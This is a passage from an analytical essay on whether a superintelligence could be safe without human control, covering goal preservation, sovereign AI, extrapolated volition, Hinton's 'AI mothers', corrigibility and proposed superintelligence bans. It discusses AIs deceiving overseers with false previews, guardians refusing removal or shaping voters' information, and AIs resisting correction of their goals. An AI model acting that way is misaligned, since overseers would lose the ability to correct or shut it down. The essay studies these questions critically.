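Domestication also requires a breeder. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they went feral, meaning that they reproduced without human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way. Domesticated ancestors don't make a feral animal safe, as dingoes, which descend from domesticated dogs, show. Landry's argument starts at this point, with machines that no longer need people. So domestication is a good reply to Hendrycks but not to Landry, unless the AI itself can act as the breeder and select its own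 parts for what people wanted. It would have to keep its goals to continue doing this for centuries.

### Copying a goal for a million years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to store complex values digitally and preserve them for an extremely long time. Error correction would repair damage to each copy, and keeping copies in different places would protect the values from local disasters. Institutions built on this could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action would interrupt them.

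The simplest kind of error correction is a majority vote. Suppose an AI keeps three copies of its goals, and that each has a probability p = 0.001 of becoming corrupted in a given year, independently of the others. Once a year it compares them and restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. This can fail only if at least two copies go wrong in the same year, which has a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

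or about 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three have to go wrong. The main term is then 10p³, and the probability is about one in 100 million. Even over a million years, that adds up to a risk of only about 1%. Seven copies would reduce it to less than one in 20,000.

A digital system can make its copying errors as rare as needed by storing more copies. Living things evolve partly because they copy their DNA less accurately than this. Boudry and Friederich cite mutation rates as low as about one in ten billion for each letter of DNA copied, but a human genome has billions of letters, so mutations still occur.

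The calculation assumes that errors in different copies occur independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a faulty software update corrupts every copy in the same way. The copies would all agree, so a vote would not detect the error. The risk of this happening over 1,000 years would be about 10%, however many copies the AI kept. Many of the most likely ways for a goal to go wrong could also affect every copy in the same way. For instance, a persuasive bad argument might convince every copy that heard it.

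It is also unclear what the AI should copy. If its goals were stored in a separate file, it could protect the file and go on learning, but today's neural networks have no such file. Even with one, the AI would have to interpret its contents, and its interpretation could change, just as judges can change what a constitution means while its wording stays the same. The AI could store an unchanged copy of its whole original self and ask that copy to rule on new cases, but the copy might poorly understand cases involving things that didn't exist when it was made.

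Ellen's main objection is that correcting bits is much easier than correcting behaviour. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file, can show that the file has changed, but not whether an unaltered program will do something harmful in a new situation. The problem is worse for effects on the outside world, because there is no original to compare them with. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* mentions the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight because bolts were missing, a fault that backing up the aircraft's software could not have fixed.

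But the AI could monitor the outside world by checking whether people are still healthy. It wouldn't need a list of every poison its factories might release if it noticed when people nearby fell ill. If error correction had also preserved its original goals, it would still try to protect people. The remaining problem is harm that builds up unnoticed and becomes apparent only late. Chemists took more than forty years to realise that the gases in refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. They found out in time, but nothing guaranteed that they would.

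## Could a superintelligence be safe without being controlled?

An AI that kept its original goals and shut its factories whenever people nearby fell ill would protect people without taking orders from them. So a superintelligence that nobody can control would not necessarily be a disaster.

Suppose an AI runs a city's water supply. It may or may not want what the residents want, and the engineers may or may not be able to overrule it:

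| | Engineers can overrule it | Engineers can't overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | It wants everyone to have clean water, and stops when an engineer tells it to | It wants everyone to have clean water, but the engineers have lost the password |
| **Not aligned** | It wants to sell as much water as possible, but the engineers stop it from draining the reservoir | It wants to sell as much water as possible, and the engineers have lost the password |

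The city with a greedy AI and no password is in trouble from the start. If the AI is greedy but the password works, the city is safe as long as the engineers pay attention and mean well. If the AI means well and there is no password, people have clean water as long as the AI continues to mean well.

The argument from "uncontrollable" to "unsafe" therefore needs a premise about values:

1. Nobody could control a superintelligence.
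2. A superintelligence that nobody controlled would have values that led it to do terrible harm.
3. So a superintelligence would do terrible harm.

The Sun has been fairly safe so far, although nobody controls it. But the Sun has no goals, and many goals would give a superintelligence reasons to push people aside, so the second premise deserves to be taken seriously. MIRI defends a version of it for AI built with present methods, but an argument for impossibility in principle would have to cover every method. Yampolskiy grants that losing control to AI doesn't necessarily mean an existential risk, and that "it just means we are not in charge". Several people have proposed ways to make that acceptable.

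### Bostrom's sovereign

Bostrom distinguishes between a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign, which has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" (quoted in Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a summary of his book). If a city tells a genie to fix the leaks, the city can decide what the genie does next. A sovereign told to keep the city healthy might fix the leaks, close a chemical plant and rewrite the building code without asking anyone.

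This definition doesn't require a sovereign to be kind to humans. In *Sovereign AI*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo likewise mentions only that a sovereign acts autonomously and may have long-range objectives. The hopeful case is a sovereign that uses its own judgment for human good.

One reason to want a sovereign is that a genie obeys whoever controls it. *From Superinelligence*, a set of reader's notes on Bostrom's book, lists the great power a genie gives its operator and its limited protection against foolish use among its drawbacks. A sovereign with good goals could refuse to help a tyrant, but it could also refuse to help anyone else.

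### Coherent extrapolated volition

Someone still has to choose the sovereign's objective. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the sovereign should do what humanity would want after much more thought. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, because Fred would have asked for that box if he had known where the diamond was.

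The AI would similarly work out what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. If Fred has decided to kill Steve but would be horrified by this once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky wouldn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

The AI would then act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake for that reason, but it probably shouldn't let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. Before he finished the essay, he had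 second thoughts about where such rules belonged.

He meant the procedure as a starting point that could replace itself with whatever humanity turned out to want. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down safely. If humanity wouldn't want such an AI at all, it should shut itself down in an orderly way.

This partly answers the objection that human values give no single target. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the idea, describes an AI that would stop a paperclip-making machine from eating people, because nearly everyone would object to that, but would not interfere in people's disagreements about pizza toppings.

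By then Yudkowsky had become much more cautious. The Arbital page recommends the goal only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with something very complicated. It suggests that the first advanced AI should carry out a limited task, and that extrapolated volition might suit the second. In a 2023 note he added that extrapolated volition "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even if they had a long time to think.

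What prompted the note was a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had found in one way of combining people's wishes. In that scheme, representatives of different people negotiate, and if they can't agree, a randomly chosen one becomes dictator. Suppose 99 people in 100 would create a heaven worth +1 to everyone, while the last would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. Without a deal, the 99 can expect

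0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than getting nothing. The hundredth person can therefore demand the whole future in exchange for not creating hell, and the others are better off agreeing. Designers could avoid this by choosing a different fallback. Yudkowsky worried that anyone who could miss such a problem, possibly including him, isn't reliable enough to build the system. That worry is about human ability, so it leaves open whether the goal is achievable in principle.

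### Hinton's AI mothers

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton made the simpler proposal that developers should stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton thinks this because he expects any smart AI agent to try to stay alive and get more control. The only example Hinton knows of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

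Yampolskiy pointed out that babies aren't really in control of their mothers, and Hinton seems to accept that. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". So his proposal is like the well-meaning water system whose engineers have lost the password. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he said that technology companies would probably resist the idea because they assume humans must always stay in control.

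The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. This isn't very convincing by itself, because an aircraft flies without feathers, and people would need reliable protection from the machine more than they would need it to feel what a mother feels. TechCentral.ie uses Thagard's criticism to make a better point, that a machine's simulated care doesn't guarantee how it will behave when its incentives change. The article also calls maternal instinct a mythologised idea that doesn't reflect how varied caregiving is. Hinton could drop the word "maternal" without losing much, since he needs an AI that cares more about people than about itself.

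The larger gap in Hinton's mother-child proposal is that he hasn't explained how to build such an AI. When asked in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, he answered "Not really," according to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026).

Hinton also said that "most of them won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct". If each of 100 such AIs independently had a 99% chance of keeping the instinct, the chance that all of them kept it would be about 37%. Those that kept it might restrain the others, but safety would then also depend on their ability to do so.

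### Handing over without being able to check

People would need to check a superintelligence's values before switching it on, because they couldn't take back power afterwards if they didn't like the result. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a widespread view among people worried about extinction that switching on an unaligned superintelligence would be irreversible, because nobody could regain control of it or change its goals.

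In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Worley says that for an AI to be aligned, it must learn humanity's values, and humanity must know enough about the AI to believe that it shares them. Nobody can yet verify that a large learned system shares humanity's values. Yampolskiy also quotes a writer who points out that a friendly AI might deceive people for their own good. If so, catching an AI in a lie, which is one of the easier signs to look for, wouldn't show that it was unfriendly.

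*From Superintelligence* mentions one possible safeguard, in which a sovereign AI shows its sponsors a preview of its plan and waits for them to approve it. This would help against honest misunderstandings. But a hostile AI could show a false preview, so the sponsors would already have to trust the AI they were checking.

Even a truthful preview has a problem, which Arbital illustrates with the ancient Greeks. Suppose they had built an AI to carry out their extrapolated volition, previewed the result, and been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They would have been tempted to override it, and so to impose their present values on everyone who came later. But if they had refused to look, to avoid that temptation, and had made a mistake in the design, the AI might have turned their world into paperclips.

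The page suggests letting one person look at the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop". That person might sit in a room full of explosives that go off if they answer "stop", so that no other information gets out. This would reduce the temptation to edit the result, but the programmers would also learn very little about what had gone wrong.

The difficulty of checking an AI's values is a strong reason not to hand over power to one today, but an AI can have good values even if nobody can confirm them.

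### Mistakes that nobody can fix

Even values that are nearly right might not be good enough. Yudkowsky thinks human psychology contains hundreds of drives. If programmers somehow gave an AI good copies of ten of them, it would ignore the others whenever they got in the way of those ten. It might act like the robots in the science fiction story *With Folded Hands*, which protect people from pain and distress at the cost of their freedom.

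Giving an AI a fixed list of moral principles is like setting a ship on a fixed course, where an error of one degree would make it miss its port by about 50 miles after 3,000 miles. Extrapolated volition is meant to be like steering towards a lighthouse, which lets the ship correct small errors as it goes, because the AI would keep working out what people would want. Yudkowsky calls this a built-in escape hatch: "If we scream, the rules change". The AI would also change the rules if it predicted that people would scream later.

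This works only if the AI is pursuing the right goal. If a fault in its method made it treat heavily sedated people as satisfied, it might sedate everyone, predict no screaming, and find nothing to fix. The escape hatch can correct many mistakes about what people want, but not a serious mistake in how the AI finds out what they want. Yudkowsky says the first version doesn't have to be exactly right, but it does have to be good enough to find a better one.

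People can live with some errors. If an AI slightly overestimated how much they like parks, they would end up with a few too many, but if it misjudged who counts as a person, the result could be horrific. So the objection is weaker against an AI with a narrow goal, such as preventing a few clear catastrophes.

### Would it stay kind?

In the interview with Zhao, Hinton responded to the worry that an AI's values would drift by arguing that an AI with deep maternal instincts wouldn't abandon them even if it could rewrite its own code. Most human mothers wouldn't switch theirs off if they could, because they know it would harm their children.

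This is a good reply to the worry that an AI would deliberately choose to stop caring. It doesn't cover changes that the AI fails to notice, or a long series of small changes that each look harmless. An AI with bad values would also protect them for the same reason. Yudkowsky noticed early on that an AI with a fixed goal wouldn't let anyone tamper with that goal. So an AI that is less likely to drift because it guards its values well is also less likely to let people correct a mistake in them.

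Balogh used a very small simulated world to test whether care can last. A "mother" network trains a "child" network to look after people who ask for water. The child has two steps to serve each request, but it also earns rewards for a task of its own, and sometimes the water is poisoned.

The child has a fixed list of harms and learns to score each action from 0 to 1 for how acceptable it is. If any action scores at least ½, a veto removes every action that scores below ½. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps are left. Serving the water would poison someone, and working on the child's own task would leave too little time to help safely. Only replacing the water passes the veto, because the child can then serve clean water on the next step.

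The mother then leaves, and the child's reward for its own task grows. The veto on harmful actions holds however large that reward becomes. A weaker safeguard that only multiplied the value of harmful actions by 0.1 could fail, because a harmful action worth 20 would still count as 2 and beat a harmless action worth 1. In tests that also included a second small world, where the child had to avoid harmful words, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

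That is encouraging for care that somebody has locked in place. But the guarantees assume that the child correctly predicts what its actions lead to, and that it can't bypass the veto or the rule for accepting updates. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep this mechanism, and that is the part of Hinton's claim that matters most for a superintelligence. Balogh also didn't test a child more capable than its mother.

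### A kind ruler is still a ruler

Even if a superintelligence ran the world kindly, wisely and forever, some people would object because humanity would no longer govern itself. Yampolskiy presents this as a choice between being cared for and being in charge. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN that AI mothers are "the wrong way to frame it", ABC 17 News reported. She wants AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency".

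Rost connects this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are free only if nobody has the uncontrolled power to interfere with them arbitrarily. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could start at any time. By this standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people if they had no effective way to contest its decisions.

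Some older objections to rule by experts apply less well to a superintelligence. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that expert rulers would need more knowledge and virtue than any group of people has shown. An aligned superintelligence might have enough of both. The objection would then have to be that people have a right to run their own affairs even when someone else would run them better. Most of us already accept something like this, since a surgeon who knows best how to treat a patient's knee still has to ask before operating.

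Defenders of a sovereign can reply that self-government is valuable, but so are peace and a cure for cancer, and people might reasonably trade some of one for the others. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that set a few background rules, which people could learn and understand, and left the details of their lives to them. Humanity might also want a guardian, in which case refusing one would go against its wishes too. But people who agreed to a sovereign today would be choosing for their great-grandchildren, who might want to reverse the decision.

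### Two guardians

Two superintelligent guardians could run the world equally well but respond differently if people voted to remove them. One would step down, while the other would refuse because it had worked out that people would regret removing it. As long as nobody holds a vote, life under the two might be exactly the same.

The guardian that would step down is corrigible. Rost cites Soares and colleagues, who define a corrigible system as one that cooperates with attempts to correct it, including shutting it down and changing its goals, despite incentives to resist. These incentives make a corrigible system hard to build. For example, a guardian that wants people to be healthy has a reason to stay in power if it expects them to do worse without it.

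The guardian may have a moral reason to refuse to step down. Yudkowsky describes a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous, is told to stop talking back, and then grants the wish, killing him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting Fred. If people voted to remove a guardian that was preventing a nuclear war, stepping down could be a terrible thing to do.

Hinton's motherly AI is closer to the guardian that refuses, since people couldn't remove it from power. An AI that followed extrapolated volition would give up power if people would want that after learning and thinking much more, but it might ignore their actual vote. People might not feel that they were governing themselves if it overruled them based on what wiser versions of them would want.

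The corrigible guardian is much safer if its builders made a mistake. They might have got hundreds of its other values slightly wrong, but if they got corrigibility right, people could remove the guardian and try again. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a problem shared by many different alignment targets* thinks anyone about to launch a powerful AI would probably see that making corrigibility its only goal would be far better than trying to give it good values. But an AI with no other goal would do whatever its operators told it, so everyone else would have to trust the operators.

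The guardian's willingness to leave when asked isn't enough if it can make sure that nobody ever asks. It could honour every vote and also control what voters read. Even if it didn't try to stay in place, after 200 years of excellent service there might be nobody left who knew how to run a power station. It would then be too dangerous for people to remove the guardian, even though they still had the right to.

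If control means that people can stop a system regardless of what it wants, then they don't control a system that stops only with its own consent. The corrigible guardian steps down because its builders shaped its motives that way, and people couldn't force it out if those motives changed.

Governments arguably have a similar problem with their armies, which could usually overthrow them. But a coup needs many soldiers to cooperate, and some might refuse or change sides, whereas a single guardian would only need to change its own mind. Rost therefore wants a technical guarantee that a governing AI can be shut down or corrected, and wants the institution responsible for doing so to have the power to do it. A switch that the AI couldn't reach or talk anyone out of using would meet that standard, but building one is the problem capability control has to solve.

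Pettit would probably regard the corrigible guardian as a master who has promised to free his slaves if they ask. That is much better than a master who has made no such promise, and people who can't fully control a superintelligence might sensibly settle for a corrigible guardian.

### What the impossibility arguments leave open

Most of the arguments for impossibility don't rule out a safe superintelligence that nobody controls:

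| Argument | Does it rule one out? |
|---|---|
| Undecidability | No. There is no method that judges every AI correctly, but a particular AI could still be safe |
| Limits on checking learned systems | No, but people might be unable to tell that they had one |
| The intelligence gap | No. It concerns people's power over the AI, and a kind AI could keep them safe without that |
| Endless exposure to risk | Only if the chance of its values going wrong stays high enough for long enough |
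| Undefined values | Only if safety requires a complete set of values that everyone shares |
| Substrate-needs convergence | Yes, if all its premises are true |

The argument from the intelligence gap shows at most that people would lose control. To show that disaster would follow, one could add the argument about undefined values, as Yampolskiy does, but an AI might avoid catastrophe without a complete ranking of outcomes. MIRI's doubts about putting any chosen goal into an AI would be a stronger addition, but they concern present methods, so the combined argument would no longer show that safety is impossible in principle.

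Substrate-needs convergence is different because, if the theory is right, good values wouldn't be enough. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo lists four things that have to go well on the usual view of alignment. Developers need a reliable way to give an AI goals and a way to select acceptable ones. They must choose goals that suit humanity and not just themselves, and the world has to use the safe systems instead of reckless ones. According to the theory, a safe system must also stay safe at scale over the long term, and there is no chance of that. If so, people would have to shut down any self-sustaining factories a guardian left behind, even if it stepped down when asked.

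## From "cannot be controlled" to "must be prohibited"

A sound proof that nobody could control a superintelligence wouldn't settle whether governments should ban one. That takes three more premises:

1. Nobody can control a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence that nobody controlled would carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.
3. No benefit of building one outweighs that risk.
4. Governments can make a ban hold, at a lower cost than the harm it prevents.
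5. So governments should ban superintelligence.

In September 2026, lawmakers in two countries proposed banning superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill, which ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted a permanent ban, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

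### The premises about danger

Nobody has proved that superintelligence is impossible to control in principle, but the argument for a ban doesn't need a premise this strong. It works about as well if nobody will know how to control a superintelligence by the time somebody can build one.

The best reply to the second premise is that an uncontrolled superintelligence might have good values. It might, but a risk can be unacceptable even when disaster is far from certain. Someone who thinks the system has a 90% chance of having good values still accepts a 10% chance that it won't.

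Some people who build AI give similar figures. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This is one person's guess, but a 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and nobody would license a power station that carried that risk. To reject the second premise, a sceptic has to argue that the chance of disaster is tiny, and few arguments for optimism go that far.

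### Bostrom's risky operation

The strongest attack on the third premise is Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom says building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. The condition is ageing and disease, which everyone has or will get.

His simplest calculation compares two life expectancies. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that goes well might cure ageing, so that people died only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which would give them about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that it kills everyone straight away, building it raises life expectancy as long as

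(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever p is below about 97%.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that developers should switch on a superintelligence immediately, because research might lower the risk first. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the population, so on this reckoning a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and research removes a fifth of what remains each year. The risk falls by 2 points in the first year and about 0.8 in the fifth, but by less than 0.7 in the sixth, so people should wait five years and then go ahead. Under many settings of Bostrom's own, more elaborate models, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

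The claim that control is impossible is hard to fit into this reasoning. If no research can lower the risk, waiting gains nothing, and the choice is between building a superintelligence now and never building one. Bostrom's simple comparison would then favour building it now, unless disaster was almost certain and would come soon. Someone with 40 years left to live could reasonably prefer 400 years, so even Landry's forecast of ruin in under 500 years might not put them off.

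The calculation deliberately counts only people already alive. Including future generations changes the answer. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a 50-year delay would take up one part in 20,000 of that future, while a 1% risk of extinction would reduce its expected length by one part in 100. Bostrom made this point himself in 2003, estimating that, on a utilitarian view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

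The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient can weigh the odds and refuse, but a company building superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would rather have their 40 years.

And the benefits may not require a superintelligence. If weaker AI could help doctors extend life to 140 years, and a superintelligence could extend it only to 200, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 30%. Bostrom's argument shows that a ban could deprive people of enormous benefits, and anyone defending the third premise has to account for that loss. But nobody knows the real numbers, so the argument doesn't show that people should take the risk.

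ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft of the bill that Sobel introduced, doesn't leave this weighing to the courts, because a developer couldn't defend itself by showing that its work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind". This is reasonable in a criminal law, since a judge is badly placed to decide whether curing ageing justifies a risk of extinction. But Parliament would then have to be confident of the third premise before passing the bill.

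### Could a ban hold?

Politicians raise the fourth premise most readily. In a House of Lords exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, one speaker pointed out that people can do AI research "in effect, anywhere". ControlAI's draft shows the difficulty. It creates no offence for work carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom, so a company could comply by moving abroad.

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, accepts in Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* that a national law doesn't solve the problem of development elsewhere, and says that only international agreements can. The draft would therefore require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and to hold ministerial meetings about it twice a year. Supporters can point to arms-control treaties that nearly every country has ratified, as a speaker did in the Lords debate in Parallel Parliament's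 *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026).

A treaty would still face secret projects, and the easiest way to catch one at present is to look for its chips. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the US House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 might manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of that size would take 3,000 of them a little over three months. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding 3,000 specialised chips if they know who bought them. ControlAI's draft would require the main suppliers of computing power to keep a register of their customers, and would let inspectors enter premises and test AI systems.

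But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, then after five years 12 chips could do the work of those 3,000. The US bill would have its new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence adjust the threshold annually. ControlAI's draft would also restrict the methods, by making it a crime to try to have AI systems do AI research with little human direction. But ideas are much harder to inspect than chips, so a ban that worked for ten years might not work for a hundred.

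A ban that some developers evade could be worse than no ban. If careful companies stop while a careless government continues in secret, the first superintelligence will come from a developer less likely to make it safe.

How much a government wants to cheat on a ban depends on whether it believes it could control a superintelligence. Sobel writes in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would endanger the country that built it as much as the rest of the world, so no country could use it as a weapon. Suppose a government would gain 10 from a superintelligence it controlled and lose 100 from one it didn't. Building one would make sense only if the government thought its chance of keeping control was above about 91%. A government convinced that the chance was zero would have no reason to build one, even without a treaty.

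If every powerful government believed that superintelligence was impossible to control, that belief would help sustain a ban. The belief that control is merely very hard would help less, because an ambitious government might think its own scientists could manage it. A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway may feel it has little to lose by breaking the ban.

An effective ban would also have drawbacks. During the pause in the US bill, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune any covered system, and some offenders could face 20 years in prison. ControlAI's draft allows sentences of up to life imprisonment. It would also have courts presume that a developer's work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence if that work had materially improved an AI's ability to hack computers autonomously. A firm that makes tools for testing its customers' security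 would have good reason to worry. These drawbacks are small next to a 10% risk of extinction, so the fourth premise mostly depends on whether the ban would be effective.

### What impossibility adds

Someone who judges only that we won't learn to control superintelligence in time can make the same argument for a ban. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence when the first one becomes possible, switching it on would be about as reckless as if control were impossible. A government deciding whether to pass a ban this year therefore doesn't need to know which view is right.

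How long a ban should last depends on whether control is impossible or just won't be achieved in time. If the worry is only that it won't be achieved in time, a ban buys time for research and should end if the research succeeds. If control is impossible, the research can't succeed, and a ban with a clause for lifting it could be lifted only by mistake.

The two views also differ on whether slowing down helps. The heads of several AI companies have called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, objects that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That would be true if control were impossible, because extra time would then be useless. But Miotti's stated reason for a ban is that no solution is in sight, and in that case more time to look for one has some value. A better objection to pacing is that it might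 not provide nearly enough time.

The purpose of safety research also differs between the two views. On the in-time view, its purpose is to make superintelligence controllable so that the ban can end. On the impossibility view, it can never do that, but it could still make weaker systems safer, help inspectors recognise a secret project, or find a mistake in the impossibility argument. Yampolskiy can therefore want more safety funding without contradicting his main claim, but he can't expect it to produce the method of control that most of its recipients are looking for.

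If control is impossible, the fourth premise is also harder to satisfy, because the ban would have to work forever. If a secret project has a 1% chance of succeeding each year, the chance that the ban survives a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Yampolskiy's argument about accumulating risk therefore counts against a permanent ban too. The yearly chance of a breach could fall as inspectors improve, or rise as the necessary computing gets cheaper. Someone who thinks humans can't keep any security system working indefinitely should be almost as pessimistic about a permanent ban as about containing a superintelligence permanently.

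### Permanent or conditional?

Suppose a conditional ban has a chance q of ending because people find a solution and recognise it, and that this would be worth V. It also has a risk r of ending by mistake, because people wrongly believe that they have a solution, and this would cost L. A permanent ban gives up the chance and avoids the risk. It is therefore the better choice only if

r × L > q × V

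If q = 0.1, V = 100 and L = 1,000, the expected value of a solution is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the threshold for r is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. If governments have a 0.5% chance of lifting the ban by mistake, the conditional ban is better by 5. If they have a 2% chance, the permanent ban is better by 10. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real values.

If q is zero, any risk above zero favours the permanent ban. This is the main way the impossibility claim affects the choice. But the result holds only if q is exactly zero, and someone who finds the arguments for impossibility persuasive should still allow for a mistake in them. Say you are 90% sure that control is impossible, and you think that if it is possible, there is an even chance that people will find a solution and recognise it. Then q is 5%, and the threshold for r is 0.5%.

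A permanent ban can also make sense to someone who rejects the impossibility claim. If q is 10%, a person who sees a 5% chance that lobbying will lead governments to lift a ban too soon should prefer a permanent one. That preference comes from distrust of the people who would decide when to lift the ban, and has little to do with whether superintelligence can be controlled.

The risk depends on how the condition is written and who judges it. A stricter test would let through fewer mistakes but also reject some real solutions. Suppose it cuts r from 2% to 0.2% and q from 10% to 6%. The value of the conditional ban relative to the permanent one then rises from 10 − 20 = −10 to 6 − 2 = +4. An exit clause can therefore be worse or better than none, depending on how well it is written.

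In practice, no ban is permanent. No British parliament can bind the next one, and Congress can repeal its own laws. Later politicians might lift a "permanent" ban because scientists had solved the problem, or because a company had persuaded them that it had solved it. The formula should therefore compare only the differences an exit clause makes to q and r, which may be fairly small. An exit clause might even lower r if it committed politicians to a demanding test, because without the clause they could repeal the ban for any reason.

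The formula also leaves out secret projects. If a permanent ban is likely to fail eventually, having a solution ready by then would be useful, which is a reason to continue safety research under either kind of ban.

### What the proposals say

There are now several proposals. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement is an open letter. One signatory, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, says more than 800 other prominent figures also signed it. MIRI's draft treaty is for governments, led by the United States and China. The rest are bills or draft bills.

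| Text | What it would ban | Stated ground | What would end the ban | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Dangers ranging from lost freedoms to extinction | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | Open letter with no legal force |
| Sobel's UK bill | AI that can seriously damage UK security because it can defeat or evade the authorities | Nobody will control it if developers use anything like today's methods | No lifting clause in the draft behind it | Introduced 8 September; not law |
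| ControlAI's draft UK bill | The same, naming the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police | An extinction threat with no solution in sight | No lifting clause | Basis of Sobel's bill |
| Sanders and Casar's US bill | AI that surpasses humans in most fields, or can destroy or disempower humanity | Humanity can't fully control such systems | None reported for superintelligence; a separate pause ends once a new department has rules in place | In committee; not law |
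| MIRI's draft treaty | AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Misalignment, conflict between states, and misuse | Development can go ahead without these risks | Proposal that no government has adopted |

Neither bill looks likely to pass. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists Sobel's as a Ten Minute Rule motion, which lets a backbencher propose a new law in a short speech. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it wasn't the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) adds that ministers were open to narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, though according to Mondaq it was unlikely to get much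 further.

Sanders introduced his Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described the legislation as still in committee. Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Congress with a Republican majority.

### Defining superintelligence by what it can do to people

The definitions differ more than they seem to. The 2025 statement and the first half of the US definition would ban an AI that beats every human at every kind of thinking, even if it runs on one isolated computer that its operators can reliably switch off. The British definition might not, because it covers only systems that can damage national security by getting past the authorities. It would, however, cover an AI that the 2025 statement doesn't, such as one that can't write a decent poem but could disable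 the computers of every police force and army unit in Britain.

Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition of superintelligence in the bill as introduced, which is almost word for word the one in ControlAI's draft. The definition creates an exemption that ControlAI may not have intended. If engineers found a way to guarantee that a brilliant AI could never defeat the authorities, that AI arguably wouldn't count as a superintelligence under the bill, and they could build it without anyone lifting the ban. Alignment would not earn the same exemption, so a benevolent AI that could overthrow the government but never would might still be illegal.

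Definitions like this can also make the first premise true by wording alone. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* uses another one, which covers systems that can "escape human oversight". Nobody can reliably control a superintelligence defined that way. But the definition doesn't show that an AI much smarter than people must be able to escape oversight, which is what Yampolskiy and his critics disagree about.

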